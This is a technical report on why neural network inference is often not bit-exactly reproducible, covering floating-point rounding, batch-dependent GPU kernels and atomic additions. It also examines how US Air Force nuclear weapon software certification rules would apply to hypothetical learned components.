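# Bit-exact reproducibility of neural network inference and the certification of nuclear weapon software

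## What is bit-exact reproducibility, and why does it matter for nuclear weapon software?

A computation is bit-exactly reproducible if repeating it gives an output identical in every binary digit. Most ordinary software has this property without special effort. A payroll program, for example, gives the same total each time it adds up the same salaries. Trained neural networks, the technology behind most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI), often lack it. The same network, with the same input, can give slightly different numbers on a different chip, with a different version of a software library, or when the computer is processing other inputs at the same time.

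In most uses this is a nuisance at worst, but in nuclear weapon software it affects how engineers come to trust a program. A certifier analyses one program on particular machines over some months. The finding protects people only if the aircraft or missile carries that same program and the program behaves there as it did under analysis. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) therefore requires the fielded configuration to be identical to the certified one.

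### Nuclear surety

Those rules belong to a wider programme of nuclear surety, the US military's term for the safety, security and control measures that guard against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force applies it to materiel, personnel and procedures alike, so the analysis of a program sits alongside locks, guards and the screening of crews. Four standards govern the whole, and their current wording comes from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). There must be measures to prevent

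- a weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, from producing a nuclear yield;
- deliberate prearming, arming, launching or releasing, except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority;
- inadvertent prearming, arming, launching or releasing, in all normal and credible abnormal environments;
- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised prearming, arming, launching or releasing of a weapon.

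The mention of digital means is recent. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

The 2024 instruction defines certification as a military department's determination that procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organisations can safely perform their nuclear functions. It defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility that an event occurs, without implying that it never will. The standards therefore leave room for argument about how much residual uncertainty is tolerable, although the detailed software rules leave much less. The Air Force applies many of these rules to Critical Signals, which are actions or messages that contribute to readying or releasing a nuclear weapon, or to making it safe.

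### Neural networks and the numbers inside them

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. In the simplest kind of layer, the computer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*, for instance one that replaces every negative value with zero:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

A layer computes many such *y* values, each with its own weights, and these values become the inputs of the next layer. A small classifier might have a few thousand weights, while a large language model has billions.

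During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a network's weights so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Inference means running the trained network, with its weights fixed, to get an output. Some systems keep training in the field, but a network used only for inference does not change. A learned component is any part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained network, whether or not training ever resumes.

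The last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A classifier takes the answer with the highest logit. For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Usually it chooses by a random draw that favours tokens with high logits. With greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest logit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial language models still give varying answers at temperature zero, so something other than the random draw must cause the variation.

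The cause is the arithmetic. Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. In an example from Thinking Machines that keeps three decimal digits, 1230 plus 23.4 is 1253.4, which is rounded to 1250. Real formats are binary. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI because it saves memory and time, keeps between two and three. From 256 to 512, it can represent only even whole numbers, so it cannot store 257 exactly. Because the computer rounds at almost every addition, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a long sum. If two logits are nearly equal, that change can determine which is larger.

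A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, like the sum in the formula above. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor. A batch is a group of inputs that the processor handles together, which is much faster than handling them one at a time.

### Six properties behind one word

Engineers use "deterministic" for several properties that come apart in practice. At least six of them matter to a certifier.

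| Property | An example in which it holds |
|---|---|
| The same stored file | A technician compares the file in the missile with the certified file, and every bit matches. |
| The same result when rebuilt | Two teams compile the same source code separately and end up with identical files. |
| Run-to-run determinism | A computer repeats one calculation a thousand times with the same inputs and gets the same bits each time. |
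| Batch invariance | A radar return gets the same logits whether the computer processes it alone or with 63 others. |
| Cross-platform reproducibility | An old chip and its replacement give the same bits for the same input. |
| Predictability on untested inputs | An engineer can say correctly what the program will do with a sensor reading that nobody has tried. |

Short experiments by Thinking Machines show that run-to-run determinism can hold while batch invariance fails. In one, a graphics processor (GPU) multiplied the same two random matrices in BF16 a thousand times and got bit-identical results every time. In another, the GPU multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied a batch of 2,048 rows, with that row at the top, by the same matrix. Mathematically, the other rows have no effect on the first row's result, but the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in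 sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Rerunning the second experiment on the same machine should give exactly the same discrepancy, but using another GPU or another version of the software library may change it.

This explains a common disagreement about AI services. A server's operator can truthfully call it deterministic, because an identical set of requests would give identical outputs. But users see its answers vary, because the batch depends on how many other people are sending requests at that moment, which users have no way of knowing.

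The table's first two properties concern files, and neither determines what the program computes when it runs. Two missiles could hold identical weights and compute different logits because their processors differ. Rebuilding a program can fail to produce an identical file for trivial reasons, as when a compiler writes the time of day into its output. For a learned component, the nearest equivalent of rebuilding is training the network again. Failure is seldom trivial in that case, because retraining usually produces different weights and therefore a different network.

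Predictability on untested inputs is somewhat separate from the rest. Bit-exactness is narrower, and means only that a result the certifier observed once, for one input, remains true of that input in the field. A cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of digits, gives the same bits on every correctly working computer, yet someone who has seen a million of its outputs still cannot guess the next. Conversely, a thermometer whose last digit flickers is not bit-exact, but it is predictable enough for a cook who wants to know whether the water is about to boil. For a network with an enormous number of possible inputs, bit-exactness may be a small part of what the certifier needs, but without it the test results might not hold in the field even for the inputs that were tested.

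### How far AI has entered nuclear systems

How much this matters today depends on whether the networks run inside a weapon or help people design or maintain one. In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, describes how its laboratories used AI to design a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The vehicle measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories used a commercial model on classified computers with no outside connection. If the model had proposed a different shape when asked again, certifiers would have had no cause to worry, because engineers can examine the finished vehicle without repeating the conversation that led to it. Much the same is true of program code that an AI writes, as long as reviewers can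 read it.

Williams separates designing and building warheads, where AI can help, from decisions on their use, which belong to the President alone. A neural network inside a weapon's navigation or arming electronics fits neither category, because it runs when someone else has decided to use the weapon. Reproducible inference becomes a certification question for networks of this kind.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the systems outside the weapon itself that leaders use to receive warning and send orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates of more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems in the American version, so "AI in NC3" can mean many things. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) judges that nuclear uses are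 "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some progress continues, for example in NC3 cybersecurity. Yuan (2026) says simply that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into NC3. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support among the applications already under way. It also warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or can be tested adequately. These accounts are compatible, since nuclear uses can be a low priority at the Pentagon while work on them continues there and elsewhere.

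The most concrete cases are in early warning. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing US systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources. These are development efforts and don't show that a neural network is in service.

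There is less evidence about delivery systems. A survey of AI in nuclear and nuclear-related systems by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) lists precision guidance and manoeuvrability in China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles. But precision guidance long predates modern neural networks, so this entry does not establish that any nuclear-capable missile uses a learned component.

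None of these accounts identifies a neural network in the path of a Critical Signal in a US weapon, but that does not rule one out. The Pentagon's surety instruction refers readers to classified documents on nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for nuclear-armed states to be required to report regularly on AI tools in their nuclear operations, which suggests that such reports are not already public. Political commitments do not rule one out either. China and the United States agreed publicly in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, as Scharre and Depp recall, and a network that checks sensor data is consistent with that pledge.

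### Two hypothetical components

Without a published design to examine, it helps to have invented ones. Neither of the following corresponds to any known system.

The navigation classifier, a small network inside a weapon system, reads data from the navigation sensors and outputs two logits, one for "consistent" and one for "suspect". The Department of the Air Force treats navigation validation, which includes confirming the target's location before the fuzing mechanism becomes active, as a Critical Signal, so its software criteria would apply to this component. A wrong "consistent" could allow arming in the wrong place, and a wrong "suspect" could disable a weapon that the President had ordered into use. Batch invariance hardly matters here because the classifier takes one reading at a time on its own processor. Cross-platform reproducibility does matter, because weapon systems can outlast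 the commercial life of their chips, and someone will eventually have to replace the processor.

The warning summariser is a large language model running on a group of shared servers. It takes in reports from satellites, radars and intelligence sources and writes a few paragraphs for staff officers, a job similar to what the Defense Innovation Unit has in mind. It sends no commands to weapons, and a person reads everything it produces. Whether the Air Force criteria would apply to it depends largely on what other software it connects to. Its arithmetic is much harder to reproduce exactly than the classifier's because the model is vastly larger, each token depends on all the earlier ones, and the batch changes with the number of officers using the servers. Even with greedy decoding, two officers could submit the same data a few minutes apart and get different summaries.

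## What do the nuclear certification rules require to be identical?

The most detailed public answer is in the Department of the Air Force's software manual, DAFMAN 91-119, which the service last amended in August 2022. According to Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (U.S. Air Force, 2025), specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite the manual and expected to publish the new version that year. The reasons for the rewrite included emerging technology and cyber requirements. No new edition seems to have become public by early December 2026, so this section uses the 2022 text. Neither that text nor Segura's article mentions machine learning.

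Most requirements in the manual come in two sentences. The first uses "shall" and ends with a code for the level of authority that can waive it. The second, which often begins "Verification activities should prove", describes the evidence the Air Force expects. Other passages use only "should". Much of the language about identity is in the "should" sentences.

A programme office, which buys and maintains a weapon system, can seek a deviation even from a "shall" requirement if it cannot meet it. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), the office should then assess the likelihood and consequence of the risk and get a designated authority to formally accept it.

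### The same program

Paragraph 8.3.3 requires a programme office to field only certified software configurations. The evidence should prove that the certified configuration "is identical to the proposed operational configuration". Bit-for-bit comparison is one permitted method, but a team could instead compare cryptographic hashes of the files, which would in practice show the same thing.

The Department of the Air Force defines software broadly enough to include a network's weights. The definition covers scripts, external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what a weapon system does (2.1.1.1). A weights file is easy to copy exactly, and the copy is easy to check. But if a network went on training in the field, its weights would soon differ from the certified ones. Paragraph 8.4 bans software that can modify its own instructions. Even if a developer argued that weights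 are not instructions, the fielding rule would still apply, and so would the requirement that developers keep constants in read-only memory (9.3.1.3).

A matching file is useful only if it was compiled from the source code that the analysts studied. The weapon carries machine code, and a dishonest developer could add something to it that isn't in the source code. Two kinds of independent review address this risk. Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) checks that software meets its nuclear safety requirements. Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) also looks for sabotage and for anything the software does beyond its authorised functions. In both, the reviewers must come from outside the developer's company or agency, and they should finish by recompiling the source code themselves and comparing the result bit for bit with what the developer delivered (4.5.1 and 4.6.2).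 Where necessary, they disassemble the compiled file, turning its machine code back into readable instructions.

The reviewers shall assemble their own tools for this. They should take from the developer only what they need to duplicate the build environment, and get everything else, including the compiler, from the original supplier. Both sides should use the same tool chain, since a different compiler would produce different machine code even from source code that contains nothing malicious. But a sabotaged compiler could insert the same flaw on both sides, and the files would still match. To guard against this, the Air Force requires developers to acquire compilers in ways that keep malicious code out, for example through "blind buys", in which the seller cannot tell that the customer is building a nuclear weapon system (8.2.11).

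If a component is a neural network, recompiling would test the code that runs it but not the weights, which come from training. Reviewers could confirm that a weights file is an exact copy of the one the developer delivered, but they would have to retrain the network to confirm that the file came from the training data and procedure the developer described.

Reviewers cannot compare a custom chip with its source code bit by bit, so they must instead verify that the two are "logically equivalent" (10.5.2), meaning that both compute the same function. This is the closest the manual comes to comparing behaviour, although engineers commonly establish equivalence by analysing the two designs mathematically, without running either.

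### The same machine and the same tools

Reviewers must carry out the final NSATE or NSCCA on hardware equivalent to the production model, running the production software, or on emulations and simulations that are "demonstrably equivalent" (5.3.1). The manual does not define that phrase. For conventional code, an emulator that executes every instruction correctly would plausibly qualify. For a network on a GPU, a reviewer would have to decide whether a simulation qualifies if it computes the same formula but does the additions in a different order, which is mathematically equivalent but could change the last digits of the result.

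When a programme office moves a component to a different processor, or rebuilds it with a changed tool chain, the reviewers should repeat whichever analysis the component normally needs, with a focus on the effects of the change (5.1.1.6 and 5.1.2.5). The navigation classifier would need this repeat analysis when its processor went out of production. The Department of the Air Force does not require the new processor to reproduce the old one's outputs, so cross-platform reproducibility is not a condition of certification. It would be useful mainly as evidence, because reviewers who knew that both chips gave the same bits for every input would have much less to analyse.

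A milder rule applies when a developer has to rebuild nuclear critical software whose source code has not changed, for example because another part of the same application has. Nuclear critical software is software that can affect a Critical Signal or block a command to make the weapon safe. The developer should retest the software and provide evidence that the nuclear critical part is identical to the previously certified version, "possibly by comparing intermediate build steps" (5.1.3.2). Intermediate steps help because the finished file may differ for reasons unrelated to that part, such as changes elsewhere in the application.

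The strictest wording about environments is in an exemption from separate design certification. The exemption covers software that the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has qualified for its own equipment, if the operating and development environments are identical to those of the original qualification. Those environments include processor architectures, operating systems, compilers and clock rates (2.4 and 2.5). If Energy Department software runs anywhere else, the Air Force programme office has to take it through certification itself. Under the Department of the Air Force's *DAFMAN 91-118*, the companion manual to the software rules, some non-specialised equipment also counts as certified only while it remains unmodified and in its intended operating environment.

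### The same execution

The same program on the same machine could still behave differently from one run to the next if it made choices while running. Several paragraphs of the certification rules restrict such choices in any software that undergoes NSATE or NSCCA.

| Paragraph | Rule | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2.1.4 | Developers follow written coding standards that mandate deterministic execution. | "shall" |
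| 8.8.2 | The system does not move data around flash memory to spread wear, if that data can directly affect software that can affect Critical Signals. An exception applies if developers have tested every possible combination of addresses. | "shall" |
| 8.15.5 | The program does not allocate memory after it has started up. | "shall" |
| 8.16.2 | The program uses nothing that contributes to "non-deterministic execution sequences". | "shall", but only for software that cancels a Critical Signal after human intent is withdrawn, or that issues a command to make the weapon safe |
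| 9.2 | Software is reproducible "during compilation and during execution". | "should" |
| 9.2.5 | The program uses the same static memory map every time it runs. | "shall" |

Paragraph 9.2 also rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program produces some of its machine code while it runs, because of "the variability of the executable from one execution to the next". The sentence containing the ban doesn't use "shall", but 9.2.5 reinforces it by adding that the evidence should prove that the software uses neither just-in-time compilation nor "run-time dependent configurations".

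The rule on flash memory extends the concern to where data is physically stored. Flash cells wear out, so many devices move data from one location to another. The data stays the same, and the move is invisible to ordinary programs. The Department of the Air Force still objects that changing addresses "degrades confidence in the verification activities". By that reasoning, a change can be unwelcome even if nobody has shown that it alters a result.

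The stated purpose of the section containing paragraph 8.16.2 is to keep software from locking up or shutting down unexpectedly. The danger is a program that hangs when an operator is trying to call off a launch. "Deterministic" here describes the order and timing of instructions, and the evidence for it should rule out dynamic memory allocation, the allocation of processors or cores at run time, and "any algorithm that uses random execution", among other things. The paragraph can look like a ban on neural networks that give varying outputs, but whether the seventh digit of a result is always the same is at most a side issue.

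### From identical programs to identical outputs

The manual's comparisons are between programs: the fielded file with the certified file, the recompiled file with the delivered one, and the copy on a disc with the original. The manual has no test in which reviewers run a program twice, or on two machines, and compare the numbers it produces, and it doesn't mention rounding or floating-point arithmetic. This suggests that the Air Force relies on deterministic execution to make identical programs behave identically.

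This works well for conventional software. The compiler fixes the order of every addition in the machine code, so the processor rounds at the same points each time. Before the main program runs, the software must load and verify all its instructions (8.5.1) and fill its volatile memory with zeros or a known pattern (8.5.4), so that nothing left over from an earlier run can affect the result. Given the same inputs, the same machine code on the same type of processor should then produce the same bits, so comparing outputs as well would add little.

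The rules require some bit-level checking of messages. Critical Signals inside the software must be complex patterns of ones and zeros that differ from one another in as many bits as practicable, so that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid pattern into another (8.12.2). The same rule covers command words and representations of the system's state. The navigation classifier's logits could not serve as such a pattern, so other code would have to compare them and issue one fixed pattern for "consistent" and another for "suspect".

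That translation removes nearly all numerical noise. If the logits are 4.1 and 1.3, a change in the seventh digit does not affect the pattern. If they are almost equal, a change that small can make the software send a well-formed pattern with the wrong meaning, which checks for corrupted messages would not catch.

### How GPU software breaks the link

Programmers who write neural network software for GPUs usually want it to be fast and to run on many models of chip, so they leave some decisions open until the program runs. Three common practices conflict with the manual, and each breaks the link between the program and its behaviour at a different point.

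Run-time compilation conflicts most directly with these rules. With CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming system, a developer can distribute kernels in an intermediate form, which the driver translates into machine code for whichever GPU is present. PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, can also generate and compile kernels while a program is running. Reviewers could compare every delivered file and find no differences, yet the machine code that ran would not be in any of them. An updated driver might also translate the same kernel into different instructions.

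Automatic kernel choice makes the configuration run-time dependent, but this is harder to spot because all the machine code may be present and certified. A library often has several kernels for the same operation, each suited to different input sizes. With one setting enabled, PyTorch times the available kernels for a common image-processing operation the first time it receives a new input size, then keeps using the fastest. Timings vary slightly, so two runs on the same machine can end up with different kernels, which may add the same numbers in a different order.

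Dynamic memory allocation violates 8.15.5 whether or not it affects the arithmetic, which it sometimes does. PyTorch normally requests GPU memory while it runs. A fast kernel may need a large working area, and if too little memory is free, the software may fall back on a kernel that needs less. The result could then depend on what else was in memory.

Developers can avoid all three practices by distributing machine code for one model of GPU, fixing the choice of kernels in advance and reserving all the memory at start-up. They cannot easily change how the GPU shares out work. Its hardware assigns blocks of a calculation to processing units as they become free, which looks very much like the allocation of cores at run time that 8.16.2 is meant to exclude. This need not affect the output. The GPU in Thinking Machines' repeated-multiplication experiment presumably distributed its work this way,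 and its results never varied. A GPU could therefore be bit-exact from run to run and still violate the determinism rule, at least in software that has to make a weapon safe.

The rules also exclude most computers that run large networks, because a weapon system shall not use a general-purpose computer system in any component that affects Critical Signals (9.6.2). This category runs from single-board computers to large workstations, which generally cannot guarantee a response within a fixed time. The Department of the Air Force recommends limiting them to jobs such as testing equipment or verifying security credentials. The rule would exclude an ordinary AI server even if its arithmetic were reproducible. Published measurements of commercial language models mostly come from such servers, so they show how neural network arithmetic behaves on hardware that the Air Force would not accept in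 the path of a Critical Signal.

A network with a few thousand weights does not need a GPU. A developer could write the navigation classifier as a few loops in C, one of the three programming languages that the manual recommends, and run it on a small dedicated processor with all its memory reserved in advance. The compiler would fix the order of the additions as it does in any other program, and the Air Force would be about as justified in relying on deterministic execution as it is for conventional code.

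### Which components the rules cover

The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe (2.2.1). The scrutiny given to a component on the route of a Critical Signal depends on whether the component has an impact. Under paragraph 3.2, it has an impact only if it can interpret the signal, or can alter it in a way that would wrongly activate a critical function or keep the system from returning to a safe state. The second condition does not apply if the receiver can verify the signal. For example, a converter that passes on an encrypted signal it cannot interpret has no impact.

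The navigation classifier would very probably be covered. A component that only supplies navigation information normally needs NSATE, and may not need even that if it can only block a launch or release and plays no part in navigation validation. Software that combines independent navigation sources into one solution "would most likely require an NSCCA", because it affects navigation validation. The classifier does something similar when it judges whether the sensors agree. NSCCA is also recommended for any component that validates a Critical Signal (5.1.2.3). Even a classifier that does not influence arming should undergo NSCCA if it shares unpartitioned memory with software that does.

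Its two possible errors do not count equally. Under paragraph 7.3, a Critical Signal that fails to get through is generally a reliability problem, whereas a failure to withdraw one is a safety problem. A wrong "consistent" would be a safety problem, but a wrong "suspect" that only kept the weapon from arming would not. The second error still matters to the Department of the Air Force, whose *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) includes preventing the "degradation of weapon effectiveness" in its definition of surety.

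The ban in 8.16.2 on non-deterministic execution sequences would cover the classifier if a "suspect" verdict caused it to issue a command to make the weapon safe. The ban might not apply if the classifier only withheld approval and other software made the weapon safe. The rules on memory maps and allocation would apply in both cases.

The warning summariser is more likely to fall outside the manual. It does not handle data for arming or releasing a weapon, and a person reads everything it writes. The Air Force exempts aircraft mission-planning software from design certification because an operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data (3.1.5.6.2). The same reasoning seems to support exempting the summariser, although the exemption does not mention it.

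Connecting the summariser to covered software could change this, because software that interfaces with covered software is itself covered, at least to the extent of retesting after changes (2.2.5). Suppose the summariser drew on the status of missiles in their silos, and its developers updated it every few weeks. The Department of the Air Force permits frequent updates of non-critical software, but the nuclear critical software should then send its status over a one-way link and accept nothing in return (A2.5). The Air Force Safety Center decides which requirements apply in a given case.

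It is much less clear which rules would govern the summariser otherwise. The Air Force's 2026 surety policy defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon, the means of delivering it, and specialised support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. This definition covers missile launch control centres, since the Department of the Air Force certifies them as part of the missile system, but it does not clearly cover a warning centre that analyses satellite data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual Number 3150.02* (2014) refers to a separate directive, S-5210.81, for the safety and security of nuclear command and control. The "S" marks the directive as secret, and the Pentagon's 2024 surety instruction still cites it as a source of policy.

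Other documents fill only part of the gap. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014), since superseded, set out guidance and responsibilities for NC3 operations. Strategic Command, which would direct US nuclear forces in a war, has an instruction on testing weapon systems and the command and control that links them. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* finds that modernised NC3 will need measures of AI reliability that this instruction does not provide, and that updated assessment protocols "remain opaque". The public rules do not establish that the fielded version of a system like the summariser must match the version that evaluators tested, though the classified rules may well require this of warning systems.

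## Why does the same network give different outputs for the same input?

Almost every difference starts with rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits stores 1004 as 1000, so the result of a sum can depend on how it groups the numbers:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, rounding removes each 4 when it is added. In the second, the two 4s are added together first to make 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. The computer rounded every step correctly in both cases. The totals differ because floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the total.

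*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Neighbouring BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, so a sum rounds up only if it exceeds 1 by more than half of that, about 0.0039. Neither small number is big enough alone, so adding them to 1 one after the other gives exactly 1. Adding them to each other first gives 0.0043, and the total then rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, both orders give the same bits for these numbers, but the order still changes the last digits when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

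GPU kernels usually add 16-bit products in FP32, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), and round the finished sum back to 16 bits for storage. This keeps errors small, but a tiny error can still change which 16-bit value is stored. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.03125 apart. If one order of addition gives 5.0156245 and another gives 5.0156255, the sums fall on opposite sides of 5.015625, the halfway point between 5 and 5.03125. The computer then stores 5 in one case and 5.03125 in the other, which makes the difference between the results roughly 33,000 times as large.

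That is unlikely to happen to any particular value, but language models produce a great many. If sums are spread evenly between neighbouring BF16 values, a discrepancy of this size changes the rounded result for about one in 33,000. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, compared 71 million intermediate values from one of the 36 attention blocks in a small language model, for a text of 4,000 tokens. At that rate, more than 2,000 of them would change, and later layers would take the changed values as inputs.

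### How a GPU adds up one layer

The main calculation in a layer is a matrix multiplication. One matrix has a row for each input in the batch, and the other has a column of weights for each output. Every entry in the result is a long sum of products. Suppose that a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so that each sum has 4,096 products. In outline, following NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA*, the GPU works like this:

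1. The kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles, for example of 128 rows by 128 columns, and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores.
2. The core loads a short stretch of the inputs and weights, multiplies them, and adds the products to a running total for each entry in its tile.
3. It moves on to the next stretch and repeats this until it has covered all 4,096 products.
4. It rounds the finished totals to the storage format and writes them to memory.

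In step 2, the circuits of an Nvidia A100 add BF16 products to the running total eight at a time, as Cankaya explains, so each total takes 512 additions. A single core computes each running total and adds the products in the same order every time, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

There may be too few tiles to keep every core busy. An Nvidia H100 has 132 cores. A batch of 2,048 rows makes 512 tiles in this layer, enough for every core, but a single row makes only 32, which would leave 100 cores idle. Programmers therefore often have several cores share each sum, a technique called split-K. In an example from Nvidia, the software cuts a sum of 4,096 products into 16 parts of 256. Separate groups of threads add up the parts at the same time, and a second kernel adds the 16 partial sums.

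Splitting a sum between cores changes how the numbers are grouped, and so how they are rounded. With three digits again, one core adding 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1000. If two cores add two numbers each, one gets 1000 and the other gets 8, and their sum rounds to 1010.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, found a way to locate these cuts in cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, whose source code is not public. In one test they made the library add up 576 numbers that were all zero except for a tiny value at the start and the pair 1024 and −1024 further along. FP32 has too few digits to hold the tiny value alongside 1024, so if all three numbers went into one running total, the tiny value would disappear and the answer would be zero. If a cut separated the tiny value from the pair, the pair would cancel out in its own part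 of the sum and the tiny value would survive.

The researchers moved the pair along one place at a time. The tiny value first survived when the pair started at position 192, so the first part was 192 numbers long. It disappeared again only when the pair started at position 383, where a second cut separated 1024 from −1024. The library had split the sum into three parts of 192 numbers each.

### Why the batch size changes the order

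The best way to keep the cores busy depends on the shape of the matrices, and the number of rows depends on the batch size. According to Yang and colleagues, cuBLAS selects a kernel based on the matrix dimensions, using a cost model that Nvidia does not disclose. For a single row, a common kind of kernel splits each sum among a group of threads, which then combine their totals in pairs, instead of dividing the work into tiles. An input may therefore go through a different sequence of additions when it arrives alone than when it arrives in a batch of 2,048, which explains how the single row in Thinking Machines' experiment could give a different result.

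The source code of some kernels shows how the output depends on the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints part of a kernel for attention, the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. For long texts, the target is about 528 pieces of work. The kernel starts with eight pieces per request and splits each sum until it reaches the target or a limit of 64 parts per sum. With one request, each sum has 64 parts. With eight requests it has nine, with 64 it has two, and with 66 or more the kernel does not split it. Among 83 kernels that AI agents had written for calculations involving batches, Bao and colleagues found 19 whose output for the same input changed with the batch.

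*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists the normalisation kernels in common language-model servers as batch-dependent, like matrix multiplication. When a model runs on several GPUs, one popular method of adding up their partial results gives an output that depends even on an input's position within the batch.

The text of other requests in a batch does not normally affect a request's output. Cankaya held one request fixed and varied the others. Changing their number generally changed the fixed request's results, but changing their text never did. Some batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical bits. Batch size also made no difference while the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Each token of a prompt has its own row, so a long prompt makes a large matrix by itself, and the library tends to use the same kernel whatever else is in the batch.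 When the model writes its reply, each request contributes only one row at a time, so batch size matters again.

How a server divides up a single request can have the same effect. Many servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed. Thinking Machines describes a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32 and handles saved and new tokens separately. If 80 of 128 tokens are saved, the kernel splits the sum into five parts, three for the saved tokens and two for the 48 new ones. If none are saved, it splits the sum into four. Two officers could therefore send the warning summariser the same report, while no one else was using it, and get different logits because the server had saved part of the report the first time.

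### Random timing or changing batches?

Thinking Machines argues that what it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis is the wrong explanation for language models. According to this hypothesis, which many descriptions of the problem give, a GPU adds numbers in a random order because it runs thousands of threads at once and nobody controls which finishes first. Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order of a reduction, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from their paper as an example of the hypothesis.

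The thousand identical multiplications are evidence against the hypothesis, because the GPU was running many threads each time. In September 2025 Thinking Machines also tested a whole server. Its researchers sent one prompt 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers. When they switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This test alone does not fully establish that changes in batch size caused the differences, since the new kernels would also have removed any random ordering in the old ones.

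Cankaya's tests close most of that gap because they used unmodified software. With the batch size, hardware and software versions fixed, repeated runs of most models gave identical bits, even on different physical cards of the same model. The exceptions all had weights compressed to integers. Yang and colleagues' work on cuBLAS supports the same conclusion. They wrote kernels that added numbers in the order they had inferred for the library, then compared the two on 110,813 matrix shapes, using ten sets of random inputs for each. The outputs matched bit for bit on all but 60 shapes, which could not have happened if cuBLAS added in random order. On those 60, a bug made cuBLAS leave out the end of the sum.

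The evidence therefore favours Thinking Machines' explanation, at least for language models on Nvidia hardware. Yuan and colleagues' own measurements are compatible with it, because the team deliberately varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) similarly calls the usual explanation incomplete rather than false.

If the batch is responsible for the differences, an investigator with the same hardware and software can reproduce a disputed output, as long as someone kept the right log. No records would make this possible if random timing were responsible. Cankaya estimates that for a typical server the log needs only one extra number each time the network runs, the batch size. If the server mixes reading prompts with writing replies, the log also needs the length and stage of each request.

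### Atomic additions

Random timing affects a result when a kernel uses atomic additions, which let many cores add to one shared total in memory. The hardware finishes each addition before starting the next, so none is lost, but it handles them in the order they arrive. Suppose three cores hold 1000, 4 and 4, in arithmetic that keeps three significant digits. The total is 1000 if the 1000 arrives first, but 1010 if both 4s arrive before it.

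The order of arrival depends on memory delays, the contents of the chip's caches and its clock speed, which may drop when the chip gets hot. The same input can therefore give different outputs on different runs.

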